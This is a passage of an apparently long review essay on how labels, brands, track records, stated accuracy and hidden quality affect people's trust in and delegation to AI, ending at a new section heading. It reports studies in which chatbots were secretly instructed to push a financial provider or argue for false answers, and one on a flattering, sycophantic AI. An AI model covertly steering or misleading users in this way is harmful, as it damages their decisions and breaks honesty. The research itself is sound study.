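A word that makes a system seem more competent can thus lower trust in it, at least when the system makes decisions about people. Ratings of competence alone would give the wrong idea of how willing people are to rely on such a system.

Leffrang and Mueller (2023), in *AI Washing*, tested whether an algorithm's label changes how much people follow its advice. In two online experiments with money at stake, participants made numerical predictions and received advice. Changing the label changed how people described the algorithm, but there was no sign that they followed its advice more. People did take more advice from a human whose label suggested greater expertise, even though the advice was the same, so the method could detect an effect of labels.

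Other names have changed behaviour. In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 568 people to receive advice from a source described by different terms. People gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot", both when predicting stock prices and when judging romantic attraction. In the five experiments of *Preventing algorithm aversion*, 1,167 people made financial or healthcare decisions with money at stake. They used an algorithm more when it was labelled as "learning", meaning that its predictions become more precise over time. That label includes a claim about performance, so people who responded to it were not relying on a name alone.

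Labels seem to matter less when people can read an AI's writing. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people received advice from an AI that tended to flatter and agree with them. A plain notice that it was an AI made no measurable difference to how they saw it. More explicit warnings lowered trust in its performance by about a tenth of a standard deviation but had little effect on its influence. In a survey experiment with 1,601 Americans, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues also found that labels did not make messages less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026). Readers could judge the arguments for themselves, which people who delegate work to an AI often cannot do.

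The effect of an AI label may depend on the text it is attached to. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment in which AI labels made true posts seem less credible and false ones more credible. The proposed explanation is that confident, data-filled misinformation fits people's idea of objective machine output better than careful science does. If so, the machine heuristic does not add the same credibility to everything an AI produces.

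### Brand, news and other people's use

A person who does not know how well a system has performed can use indirect evidence. A respected company has a reputation to lose, news of AI successes shows that some systems are capable, and other people's continued use suggests that they have not found a serious fault. This evidence can be informative, but it can also mislead, because it may concern a different product or task, or because the other users may have checked the system no more than this person has.

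*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) comes close to testing the effect of brand. Participants chose between two providers of index funds. One was certain to leave them with more money, but it was difficult to work out which. Some participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one of the providers. Compared with people who had no adviser, the share who chose correctly was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted the better provider and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one.

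For another group, the researchers presented the chatbot as belonging to the participant's bank, and its influence was about the same. Brands may still matter, however. Participants also learned that the bank would profit from their choice, so confidence in its expertise and suspicion of its motives might have offset each other. The bank was played by another participant and had none of a real bank's reputation. The chatbot also gave arguments, so people could judge it by more than a name.

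National origin works somewhat like a brand, and a 2026 opinion poll by the research company Public First suggests that it affects trust and perceived capability differently. The Next Web reported that respondents in both rich and emerging economies tended to see China as the leader in AI capability, but trusted models from their own country most, followed by those from Japan and the United States. Someone can think a foreign system is extremely capable and still doubt whose interests it serves. The poll did not measure which models respondents used.

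There is little evidence about how public messages affect trust in AI. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested short videos that presented language models, the systems behind chatbots, as machines, tools or companions. Participants then answered factual questions with help from a fictitious model that was sometimes wrong. The videos changed which mental capacities people thought language models had, but not how much they relied on the fictitious model's answers overall. But the videos were about what language models are like, and a report that an AI had outperformed doctors or mathematicians might affect reliance more.

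Other users' opinions influence trust more directly. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), an experiment with 4,927 people, some participants saw social feedback alongside AI-generated answers to search queries. Positive feedback increased trust in the answers and negative feedback reduced it. Participants also trusted generated answers less when they knew AI had written them than when the answers looked like ordinary search results. Familiarity with a search engine may increase trust more than the supposed intelligence of an AI does.

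Very little of this research measures delegation. Studies by Logg and colleagues and by Chacon and colleagues showed that labels can change how much advice people take, and the "learning" label increased the use of an algorithm. The evidence for the machine heuristic consists mainly of ratings and stated intentions. The sham-AI studies measured expectations and performance but didn't let participants decide whether to use the AI.

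Webb (2026) registered a trial, *AI & Delegation and Source Labelling*, that would help fill the gap for brands. In it, 600 Australian adults would choose credit cards and then accept or override a recommendation from a "Bank Advisor", an "AI Advisor" or an unnamed source. Some would first receive feedback on their earlier choices, to test whether a bank's name protects trust after a bad result. The registry lists no results. Participants would see the recommendation before deciding whether to accept it, so the trial would measure reliance on advice more directly than willingness to hand over a task without seeing the result first.

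## What starting belief is reasonable, and how experience changes it

A person who has seen none of an AI's results may reasonably expect it to be right about 70% of the time. People form similar expectations about most things they use for the first time. They make a mistake if their estimate is far from the AI's actual accuracy, or if they keep a reasonable estimate after results no longer support it. An experiment that collects only one estimate from each person can detect only the first mistake.

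### Reasoning from similar systems

Few people test a kitchen thermometer before cooking with it, because nearly all of them are accurate enough. The same reasoning supports some trust in an untested AI, since what a person knows about a class of systems is evidence about its members. In late 2026 that evidence is strong for the best public models, which write working software, prove new theorems and answer specialist questions that few people could. It would be unreasonable to expect one of these models to do no better than a coin toss on an ordinary question. Someone who has never tested a model can also draw on published test results, or on the experience of a colleague who has used it for the same job all year.

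*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a pooled analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour. Algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average, and did better far more often than they did worse. A person who knew only this would have good reason to prefer a formula whose performance they had never seen.

But AIs are much less alike than thermometers. The strength of the best models matters to a delegator only if the delegator is using one of them, and people often don't know whether they are. A company's website may offer "our AI assistant" without naming the model, and a chatbot may run on a smaller model than the one in the news. The same model can also do well on one task and badly on another, or perform worse for a population whose cases look different from those it handles well.

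A capable model can still give wrong answers if someone has instructed it to. In three of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the advisers ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which could have answered the questions correctly. Some advisers were always wrong because the researchers had instructed the model to argue for false answers. Knowing GPT-4.5's general ability would have misled the people talking to these advisers. In the first experiment, participants who had met an always-wrong adviser rated honest error and deliberate misdirection as about equally likely explanations for its wrong answers.

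Knowing what kind of system an AI is usually gives people a better basis for comparing it with an alternative than for estimating how often it will be right. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict how US states ranked, from 1 to 50, by number of departing airline passengers. Participants could bet on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. Those who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place 30.4 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to place 16.7. The actual figures were 6.0 for the model and 2.2 for people. Both estimates were far too high, but participants were right to expect the model to do better, so anyone who bet on it for that reason made the better choice.

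Someone choosing between the AI's judgement and their own mainly needs to know which is more likely to be right. The AI's actual accuracy rate matters more when they are deciding how much of its work to check, or whether the job is worth doing if the AI will get it wrong most of the time.

### The mean and the weight of a belief

Statisticians often describe a belief about a success rate with a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate between 0 and 100% is. Two numbers fix the curve. The mean is the accuracy the person expects. The weight is the number of observations the belief is worth, so a belief of 70% with a weight of 10 is as firm as if the person had started from no opinion and watched the AI get 7 answers out of 10 right. Each new result then counts as one more observation:

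new belief = (weight × starting belief + correct answers seen) / (weight + answers seen)

Suppose two people both expect the AI to get 70% of its answers right, and it then gets only 3 of its first 10 right. For the person whose starting belief is worth 10 observations, the new estimate should be (7 + 3) / (10 + 10), which is 50%. For the person whose starting belief is worth 2 observations, it should be (1.4 + 3) / (2 + 10), or about 37%. An experimenter who asked both people only for their starting estimates could not have detected this difference in how strongly they held them.

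The more the systems in the class differ in accuracy, the lower the weight should be. In this model, the standard deviation of accuracy across the class is √[*m*(1 − *m*) / (weight + 1)], where *m* is the mean. At a mean of 70%, a weight of 10 fits a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, and a weight of 2 fits one of about 26 points.

The strength of recent models is a reason to start with a high mean for an untested AI, but the variety among systems and tasks is a reason to give that mean little weight. A person can accept both arguments by starting at 70% or 80% and being ready to abandon that figure after a handful of errors. Much seemingly misplaced faith in AI could come from giving a reasonable mean too much weight.

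### How fast people learn from results

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju set out to measure both numbers in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Their 240 American participants worked with one simulated AI on three tasks of ten items each: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. On each item, participants could answer themselves or let the AI answer.

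The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the picture questions. They based this ranking on how language models had performed on tests of the three skills, but the exact figures are stylised. The grammar items had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right more often than the AI. Participants did not know these rates, and each saw the tasks in one of six orders.

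After every item, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even if they had chosen to answer themselves. They then estimated how likely the AI was to get the next item right. They had better information than most people who delegate to an AI, since someone who does a job alone rarely learns how the AI would have done it.

To find the weight of each starting belief, the researchers asked participants before each task what they would believe if the AI's next answer were correct, and what they would believe if it were incorrect. In the Beta model, the gap between the two replies equals 1 / (weight + 1). Someone who starts at 70% should reply 73% and 64% if the weight is 10, or 80% and 47% if the weight is 2.

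Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula prescribes given their own replies. The estimated rate was 0.52 of this Bayesian step, or 0.47 to 0.49 when the researchers treated inconsistent replies more leniently. A person at 70% with a weight of 10 should drop by 6.4 points after one error. At the measured rate, they would drop by about 3.3 points, as if their belief had the weight of about 20 observations. If the same rate held over the whole worked example, three correct answers in ten would bring them down to 60% instead of 50%.

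The true rate may be somewhat higher than half. People probably find the hypothetical questions hard, and random error in their replies would push the estimate towards zero even if everyone learned perfectly. The 0.52 comes from 3,430 updates, fewer than half of the items, because the strictest analysis kept only cases where the replies made sense. The analysis also subtracted each person's average change within a task, so it measures how differently people responded to successes and failures, and is a less direct guide to how much their beliefs changed overall across ten items.

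When people learn slowly, their starting belief has more influence. That belief was about 8 points higher for each point of general trust in automation on a five-point scale. After adjusting for general trust, it was also 2.3 points higher for each point on the AI literacy scale. People with higher literacy scores may have had a sound reason to start higher, if they knew more about how capable recent systems are. People who like AI may also score higher on both literacy and starting belief, and the study can't separate these explanations.

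Participants had almost no idea which tasks the AI would do well. After Biswas and colleagues adjusted for the belief that people carried over from the previous task, starting beliefs in the second and third tasks differed by less than three points between grammar, travel and pictures, although the AI's accuracy differed by sixty points.

### Carrying a belief from one task to another

People whose belief in the AI's competence was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher in the main analysis, and about 4 points higher in a simpler one. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational. On their benchmark, a rational person would start afresh with each task, because an AI's success at grammar is no evidence of how well it plans travel.

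That benchmark is too strict. A Bayesian starts afresh on each task only if the AI's accuracy on one task carries no information about its accuracy on another. The participants had no reason to assume this, since they were dealing with the same AI throughout and capable models tend to be better than weak ones at many things. Good work on one task is therefore some evidence that the AI is capable.

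Suppose a delegator thinks an unnamed assistant is equally likely to run on a strong model, which gets 80% of answers right on every task, or a weak one, which gets 50%. The delegator should start by expecting 65% accuracy. If the assistant then gets 8 of 10 grammar questions right, the probability that it runs on the strong model rises to 87%. Its expected accuracy on travel plans rises to 76%, even though the delegator has seen none, because the grammar answers are evidence about which model would write them.

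How much of a user's belief about an AI's accuracy should carry over from one task to another depends on how closely accuracy on the two tasks is related. The experiment can't show how close that relationship usually is, because it included only one AI, whose accuracies the researchers had picked. Carrying the belief over was misleading for that AI, which did well on pictures but very badly on grammar. A user of a real multipurpose assistant could reasonably carry over 3 points in 10, or more.

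How much carried over is also somewhat uncertain. Some people are generous to AI in every task, so they end one task and start the next with high beliefs even if they learn nothing in between. When the researchers compared each person only with themselves, the carry-over fell from about 3 points in 10 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. That check probably understates the carry-over because each person had only two transitions. A high starting belief in the second task lowers the measured change in starting beliefs but tends to raise the belief at the end of that task, which pushes the estimate down.

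The random order of the tasks provides cleaner evidence of the effect of experience. A participant's disposition could not affect which task came first, so a difference that depends on the previous task's accuracy must come from experience. Starting beliefs rose only slightly, by 0.88 points for every 10 points of accuracy in the previous task. Someone who had just seen the AI get 90% right would start about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get 30% right.

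### Turning away from an algorithm that errs

Slow learning seems to contradict algorithm aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues' name for the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people used details from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done on their course. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. They all then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

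Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. This held in all four experiments that varied what people had seen, including one in which the human forecaster was not the participant. Across the project, 83% of the people who watched both the model and a human saw the model do better, but they were still among those least likely to choose it. Seeing the human make errors did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on the human.

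The airline experiment, in its larger version with 1,036 people, shows what happened to their beliefs.

| | Expected by people who had seen no forecasts | Expected by people who had seen ten from the model and ten of their own | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: states placed exactly right, out of 50 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| Participant: states placed exactly right, out of 50 | 16.7 | 8.6 | 2.2 |
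| Model: average error, in ranks | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| Participant: average error, in ranks | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

Seeing the forecasting model perform made people's estimates of its exact hits more accurate, but they still expected more than twice as many as it achieved. The rate they expected fell from 61% to about 32% after ten forecasts, of which roughly one would have been exactly right. Under the Beta model, a starting belief worth about seven observations should change by about this much, so people did not overreact on this measure. They did overreact when estimating the model's average error, because their first guess was close and experience made it less accurate.

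Even after seeing the errors, people on average expected the model to be more accurate than themselves on both measures, but many still chose themselves. Among participants who thought the model would make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human. Aversion therefore depended partly on how people acted on their beliefs, and their choices can change more sharply than their beliefs do.

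A desire for control may explain some of this. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) report in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. If they objected only to the algorithm's accuracy, being able to make small changes would give them little reason to use it.

Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes as humans can. Drawing attention to an algorithm's ability to learn can reduce this avoidance. If the assumption were true, it would justify treating the same error differently when an algorithm makes it than when a human does. The Beta formula counts old and new results equally, which is right for a forecaster who never changes, but early errors should count for less if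 the forecaster is improving.

Later research disagrees about how general algorithm aversion is. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* calls the evidence for sensitivity to a single error robust across domains. According to *The guarded engagement loop*, reactions vary more than the early findings implied, and may depend on the task, the user's expertise and whether the user can verify the output. Users of language models can also respond to an error in ways that the forecasting experiments did not allow, such as continuing to use a chatbot but giving it easier work. The experiments by Darrah and colleagues, which found no aversion to a good but imperfect algorithm, fit the more cautious view that reactions vary.

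The kind of mistake seems to matter. Across four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing them make "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Raising participants' expertise weakened the effect in the first experiment.

A blatant mistake need not be a serious one. A chatbot that miscounts the letters in a word has done no harm, but the user may now doubt its answers on tax law. So the effect of blatant mistakes on trust need not conflict with a 2021 study by Renier and colleagues. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that people in that study lost trust in algorithms quickly after errors, regardless of their severity.

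The simple Beta model can't represent this doubt because it treats all errors alike. A more detailed model could count a mistake that competent systems almost never make as strong evidence that this system isn't competent. That inference is more reliable for people than for AI, because language models can fail at things people find easy and still succeed at things people find hard.

Whether a method seems normal may also affect how people judge its errors. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) ran two studies with 1,199 people to test whether conventionality affects how people compare human and algorithmic mistakes. If people judge algorithms harshly partly because using one is unusual, they should become less harsh as AI becomes the ordinary way to do a job.

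The fourth chatbot experiment by Jones and colleagues provides a more recent comparison of human and machine track records. Participants had five conversations with an adviser and learned the correct answer after each one. In the last conversation, the adviser always disagreed with them. AI advisers that had been right all four times before won 90% of these disagreements, and those that had been right half the time won 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was human or an AI, but 94% of those with an AI recognised it.

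People therefore seemed to learn more from a machine's record than from a person's, much as Dietvorst and colleagues had proposed. But here participants sensibly distinguished good AIs from mediocre ones rather than turning against AI in general. Even the mediocre AIs persuaded them slightly more often than the best human advisers did.

### When nobody reveals the answers

A person can apply the Beta formula only if they know which answers were correct. Jones and colleagues withheld that information from all participants in their second experiment and from half of those in their third. The table shows how often AI advisers won the final disagreement after being always right or always wrong in four conversations.

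| Experiment and final question | Correct answers revealed? | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: a question the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second: a question the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third: a question the participant had confidently answered correctly | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third: a question the participant had confidently answered correctly | No | 38% | 48% |

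An adviser's record made a large difference when the answers were revealed, but no detectable difference when they weren't. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. At this point in the third experiment, the adviser always argued for a false answer, so whenever the adviser succeeded, someone gave up a correct answer they had felt sure of.

The 61% in the first row comes from people who had just seen the adviser fail four times in a row. Their trust may or may not have been a mistake, depending on the weight of their starting belief. A belief of 70% worth 10 observations should fall to 50% after four errors, which makes the adviser no better than a coin toss on a two-option question. A participant who was also unsure would lose little by agreeing. If the belief were worth only 2 observations, it should fall to 23%, and the participant would do best to pick the answer the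 adviser didn't choose.

In the second experiment, people who never learned the answers still noticed some difference between accurate and inaccurate advisers. During the first four conversations, always-right advisers won 83% of disagreements and always-wrong ones won 53%. Participants had strong opinions about these questions, and false arguments persuaded them less. Afterwards they rated the always-wrong adviser as incorrect more often (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they followed both advisers equally on the final question.

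One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that people without an answer key judge the AI's answers by their own conclusions. The always-wrong adviser gave the same wrong answer as each participant on two of the first four questions. It disagreed on the other two and persuaded the participant about half the time. A participant who counted every agreement as a correct answer would give this adviser about 3.1 out of 4 and the always-right adviser about 3.7. A starting belief of 70% with a weight of 10 would then rise to 72% for the always-wrong adviser and 76% for the always-right one.

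If this is what happens, an AI can appear to have a good track record simply because it is persuasive. A user who accepts a wrong answer counts it as a success, which makes them slightly more willing to accept the next one. Naito and Shirado's box game avoided this problem by showing people each result, and even then beliefs moved only a few points over five rounds.

Jones and colleagues point out that ordinary use of AI often resembles the condition without answers. People tend to consult chatbots about things they don't already know, so they have trouble spotting errors. The results of financial or dietary advice may take years to appear. A job application may be rejected for many reasons other than its AI-written cover letter.

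## What changes when people learn how accurate the AI is

People who never find out which answers were right cannot work out an AI's accuracy themselves, but someone else can measure it and tell them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of telling people, using AI advisors that ranged from fairly good to worse than random guessing.

The study used transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. In each episode, three contestants claimed to be the same person, such as an army captain who climbed mountains. The real one had to answer truthfully, while the other two could lie. The 545 participants each read five transcripts and guessed who the real person was. A random guess would be right one time in three. They then saw an AI's guess beside their own on each transcript and chose which to submit. They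 earned $3 if their final guess was correct on one randomly chosen transcript.

The AI had been right on one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. About half the participants learned this figure before choosing, while the others learned only that an AI had also made guesses.

| AI's accuracy | Did participants know it? | Their accuracy alone | Transcripts on which they switched to the AI's guess | Final accuracy | Change in points |
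|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 22% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 14% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24% | 37.5% | −2.3 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 25% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 23% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

People who weren't told the AI's accuracy switched to its guess about equally often whichever advisor they had. At the end, their estimates of how often it had been right also differed little between advisors, ranging from 54 to 58% of the transcripts. Another 181 people, offered $1.50 for a correct estimate, predicted before seeing any of the AI's guesses that it would be right on 63 to 64%. That is close to the 62% in Naito and Shirado's box game, but more generous relative to chance, because random guessing here would be right only a third of the time.

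Users expected about 60% accuracy, which was correct for the best advisor, so learning the true figure gave its users no reason to behave differently. For the worst advisor, that expectation was three times too high, and uninformed users gave up enough correct answers to end 4.6 points below where they had started. They would have lost more, but many of their switches replaced one wrong contestant with another. Users of the middle advisor also expected too much of it, but it was right 40% of the time, about as often as they were, so following it did little harm. Neither change for that advisor is statistically distinguishable from zero.

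The benefit of disclosure is less clear from final accuracy, which was almost the same for informed and uninformed users of the worst advisor. The informed group happened to start with lower accuracy, before learning anything about the AI. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that this group gained 0.4 points, but their accuracy figures give a loss of 0.4. Its change was still about four points better than the uninformed group's, a difference that is statistically significant but not by a wide margin. Part of this difference may be luck, since the uninformed group started with more correct answers and so had more to lose from a bad advisor.

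People did not make full use of the best advisor even when they knew its accuracy. Always submitting its guess would have made them right 60% of the time, but both groups scored below 48%. On average, these participants thought their own guesses were 60% likely to be right, when only about 37% were. Someone who rates their own guesses that highly would see no advantage in an AI with 60% accuracy.

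Each advisor had its own set of five transcripts, which makes comparisons between advisors unreliable. On their own, people got 28% of the worst advisor's transcripts right, compared with 41% and 37% for the other two sets, so the worst advisor's set was probably harder. Comparing informed with uninformed users avoids this problem because both groups read the same transcripts.

The researchers also built all three advisors from the guesses of one AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, which had been right on 74 of 132 transcripts. They made the worst advisor by combining one of its correct guesses with four of its mistakes. An AI that was actually this weak might make errors that are easier to notice. Finally, the accuracy figure described the same transcripts that participants saw. In ordinary use, the figure comes from other cases, and the user has to judge whether it still applies.

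### Stated accuracy against observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examines people's trust in a model when they have both a published accuracy figure and some experience of their own with it. In the first of its three experiments, 1,994 people predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their date again. After each prediction, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some had read that the model was right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, and others had read nothing about its accuracy. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, so the groups differed only in what they had read about it.

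In the first twenty cases, people followed the model more often when told it was 90 or 95% accurate than when told it was 60 or 70% accurate. People given no figure followed it about as often as those told 60 or 70%. Finding no difference between these groups does not prove they were equal, but the result agrees well with the estimates people give when asked how accurate an unknown AI is.

Participants then learned how many of the twenty cases they and the model had got right. The model's score was always 80%. After this feedback, the model's stated accuracy accounted for about 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to its answer, down from about 6%. Paying some participants ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference at either stage.

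In the second experiment, the model scored either 55% or 100% on the first twenty cases. Among people who saw it score 55%, those who had been told it was 90% accurate no longer followed it detectably more often than those who had been told 60%. In the third experiment, the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and they still had some influence even after people saw the model score 55%. The observed score had an effect regardless of which figure people had read.

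Giving up on the 90% figure after a score of 55% was reasonable. A model that is right 90% of the time would get 11 or fewer of 20 cases right about once in 17,000 tries, so the more likely explanation is that the figure does not apply to these cases. A score of 80% is much weaker evidence. Someone who has read that a model was right on 95% of several hundred similar cases should lower their estimate only a little after seeing it get 16 of 20 right.

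Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added a score for how confident the model was in each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy again both affected how often people followed the model, but the effects of stated accuracy were small. When the model went on to score 55%, people told it was 90% accurate switched to its prediction after a disagreement 5.5 percentage points more often than people told it was 60% accurate. Their average estimate of the chance that a given prediction was correct was only 2.7 points higher, whereas it would have been 30 points higher if people had taken the stated figures at face value.

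The confidence scores had a larger effect on what people believed, raising their estimates by 7.2 points in the same groups, but did not reliably affect whether people followed the model. Rechkemmer and Yin think people may rely too heavily on observed accuracy, given how few cases it came from.

People also have trouble interpreting a percentage. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to detect deception with a machine's help. They trusted its predictions more when they were shown its accuracy, even if the stated accuracy was 50%. Restating the 50% as a frequency removed nearly all of this effect, which suggests that some people had taken the presence of a number as a sign of quality. However, in another deception-detection study, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), guidelines and an accuracy statement did not significantly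 increase trust.

Understanding an AI's accuracy better may not change how people use it. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* that familiar analogies can make a stated accuracy easier to understand, but do not necessarily improve how people rely on the system or how well they perform with it. This fits the modest effect of the accuracy charts in Spitzer and Holstein's income task.

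### Hidden quality and the market for lemons

When buyers cannot judge quality, this may also affect which products are on sale. The economist George Akerlof argued this in 1970 about used cars, some of which are "lemons" with defects that the seller knows about but the buyer cannot see. Buyers who cannot tell the cars apart will pay only what an average one is worth to them. If that is less than the owners of good cars will accept, good cars leave the market. Average quality then falls, so buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave.

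Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, apply this argument to AI. If a share λ of the AIs on sale are lemons, and a good AI and a lemon are worth *u*<sub>H</sub> and *u*<sub>L</sub> to the user, the most that a buyer should pay for an AI of unknown quality is

price = (1 − λ)*u*<sub>H</sub> + λ*u*<sub>L</sub>

In the experiment, delegating a decision to a good AI was worth 27 coins on average, compared with 4.5 for a lemon. The price is 20.25 coins if 30% of the AIs are lemons and 13.5 if 60% are. Suppose a good AI costs 15 coins to provide. Its sellers can stay in business when 30% are lemons but not when 60% are, and once they leave, the price falls to 4.5.

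In theory, honest advertising can prevent this. If sellers can prove their quality at no cost, the best one will publish its figure. The next best will then publish too, to avoid being mistaken for something worse, and so on down to the worst. But this depends on buyers treating a missing figure as a bad sign. Participants in Yin and colleagues' experiment treated a model with no stated accuracy much like one with a stated accuracy of 60 or 70%, so a company whose AI is right half the time would do better to publish nothing.

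Erlei and colleagues tested how buyers behave when some AIs are low-quality "lemons". Their 330 participants made thirty binary decisions in which they checked skin images for cancer, assessed loan applications, or judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AIs. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten AIs were lemons, depending on the group.

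Some participants saw only the AIs' names. Others saw an accuracy label for each, which exposed two thirds of the lemons. The remaining lemons had labels as high as the good AIs' because the accuracy test had not revealed their poor training data. A final group faced nine lemons but also saw a rating of data quality, so they could identify the one good AI. The table shows how often a person would be right if they delegated every decision to an AI chosen at random from those that looked best.

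| Lemons among the ten AIs | Names only | Accuracy shown | Accuracy and data quality shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | not tested |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 90% |

Erlei and colleagues assumed, from earlier studies, that people would answer correctly about 55% of the time on their own. Someone that accurate should delegate when there are three lemons, but with six only if they can see the accuracy labels. With nine, they should delegate only if they can also see data quality.

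Participants moved in this direction, but not nearly far enough. Across the groups that saw names or accuracy labels, they delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. Their estimates of the number of lemons did not improve significantly over time, even though the share of lemons never changed and they learned after every decision whether the answer had been right. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju measured similarly slow learning.

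Accuracy labels led people to choose better AIs but had no detectable effect on how often they delegated. The labels added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions when there were three lemons and 0.8 when there were six. With nine lemons, three of the four AIs with high labels were still lemons, so the gain was only about 0.3, too small to distinguish from zero.

Showing data quality as well added about three correct answers in every ten. This group could have been right 90% of the time by always delegating to the good AI, but they delegated only 58% of decisions. As a result, the average participant got about five fewer answers right over the whole task. Like the users of the best advisor in the game-show experiment, they had the information they needed and still often preferred their own judgement. Overconfidence or a wish to stay in control could explain this, but the study did not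 measure either.

The experiment covers only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument, because prices were fixed and no sellers could enter or leave. Few real products are also as bad as its lemons, which were right 15% of the time on questions with two answers, much worse than a coin toss. If buyers do respond this weakly, however, the likelier danger may be that bad AIs keep their customers. Even when nine in ten AIs were lemons, people gave the AIs a third of the work.

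### Why one accuracy figure can mislead

Some of the lemons in that experiment had labels showing high accuracy, but the labels were useless for the decisions participants faced. Real accuracy figures can be useless in the same way, even when the test is reported honestly.

An accuracy figure can mislead people because the test may measure a different task from the one they use the AI for. Answering multiple-choice medical questions, for example, differs from advising a patient who has forgotten to mention the most important symptom. The test may also cover a different mix of people. An AI could be right about 95% of patients overall but only 68% of a group that made up a tenth of the test cases, if it was right about 98% of the rest. The average would badly mislead a patient from the smaller group.

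Even if the AI performs as well in use as it did in the test, its accuracy may not be the number the user needs. Suppose a skin-cancer detector is right about 90% of cancers and 90% of harmless spots, and half the test images show cancer. In a clinic where one spot in a hundred is cancerous, its accuracy is still 90%, but for every 1,000 spots it will give 108 warnings, of which only 9 will be correct. A doctor who took "90% accurate" to mean that a warning is 90% likely to be right would overestimate the chance of cancer by a factor of about eleven.

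People also choose which cases to hand over to the AI. If they keep the easy ones, its accuracy on the rest may be lower than its average. The game-show transcripts are weak evidence for this, because the set on which GPT-4 had made the most mistakes was also the hardest for people.

Some users notice these problems without any training in statistics. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 people with no technical knowledge of AI about tools for tasks such as estimating diabetes risk and driving a car. Almost all understood error rates, but many struggled with margins of error. A few pointed out that a figure for the whole model was too general to explain a particular decision. When safety or bias was the concern, some wanted separate results for different conditions, and one asked how well the car performed in the rain.

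### What the EU requires providers to disclose

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires this kind of detail for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring and in deciding who gets credit. Under Article 13, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name must supply instructions to the organisations that use them. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy in testing, the accuracy that can be expected in use, and the metrics used to measure it. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. Where appropriate, they must include how well the system performs for the specific groups of people it is meant for, and relevant information about its training data.

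These duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

Instructions for an organisation may not reach the employee who sees the AI's output. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting information about quality next to the decision, using a few clear indicators rather than exhaustive technical detail. Article 13 also does little for private users, because the Act does not count someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes as a deployer. A person who asks a chatbot about their savings has no right under this article to know how often it is wrong.

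## What changes when people learn about the training data

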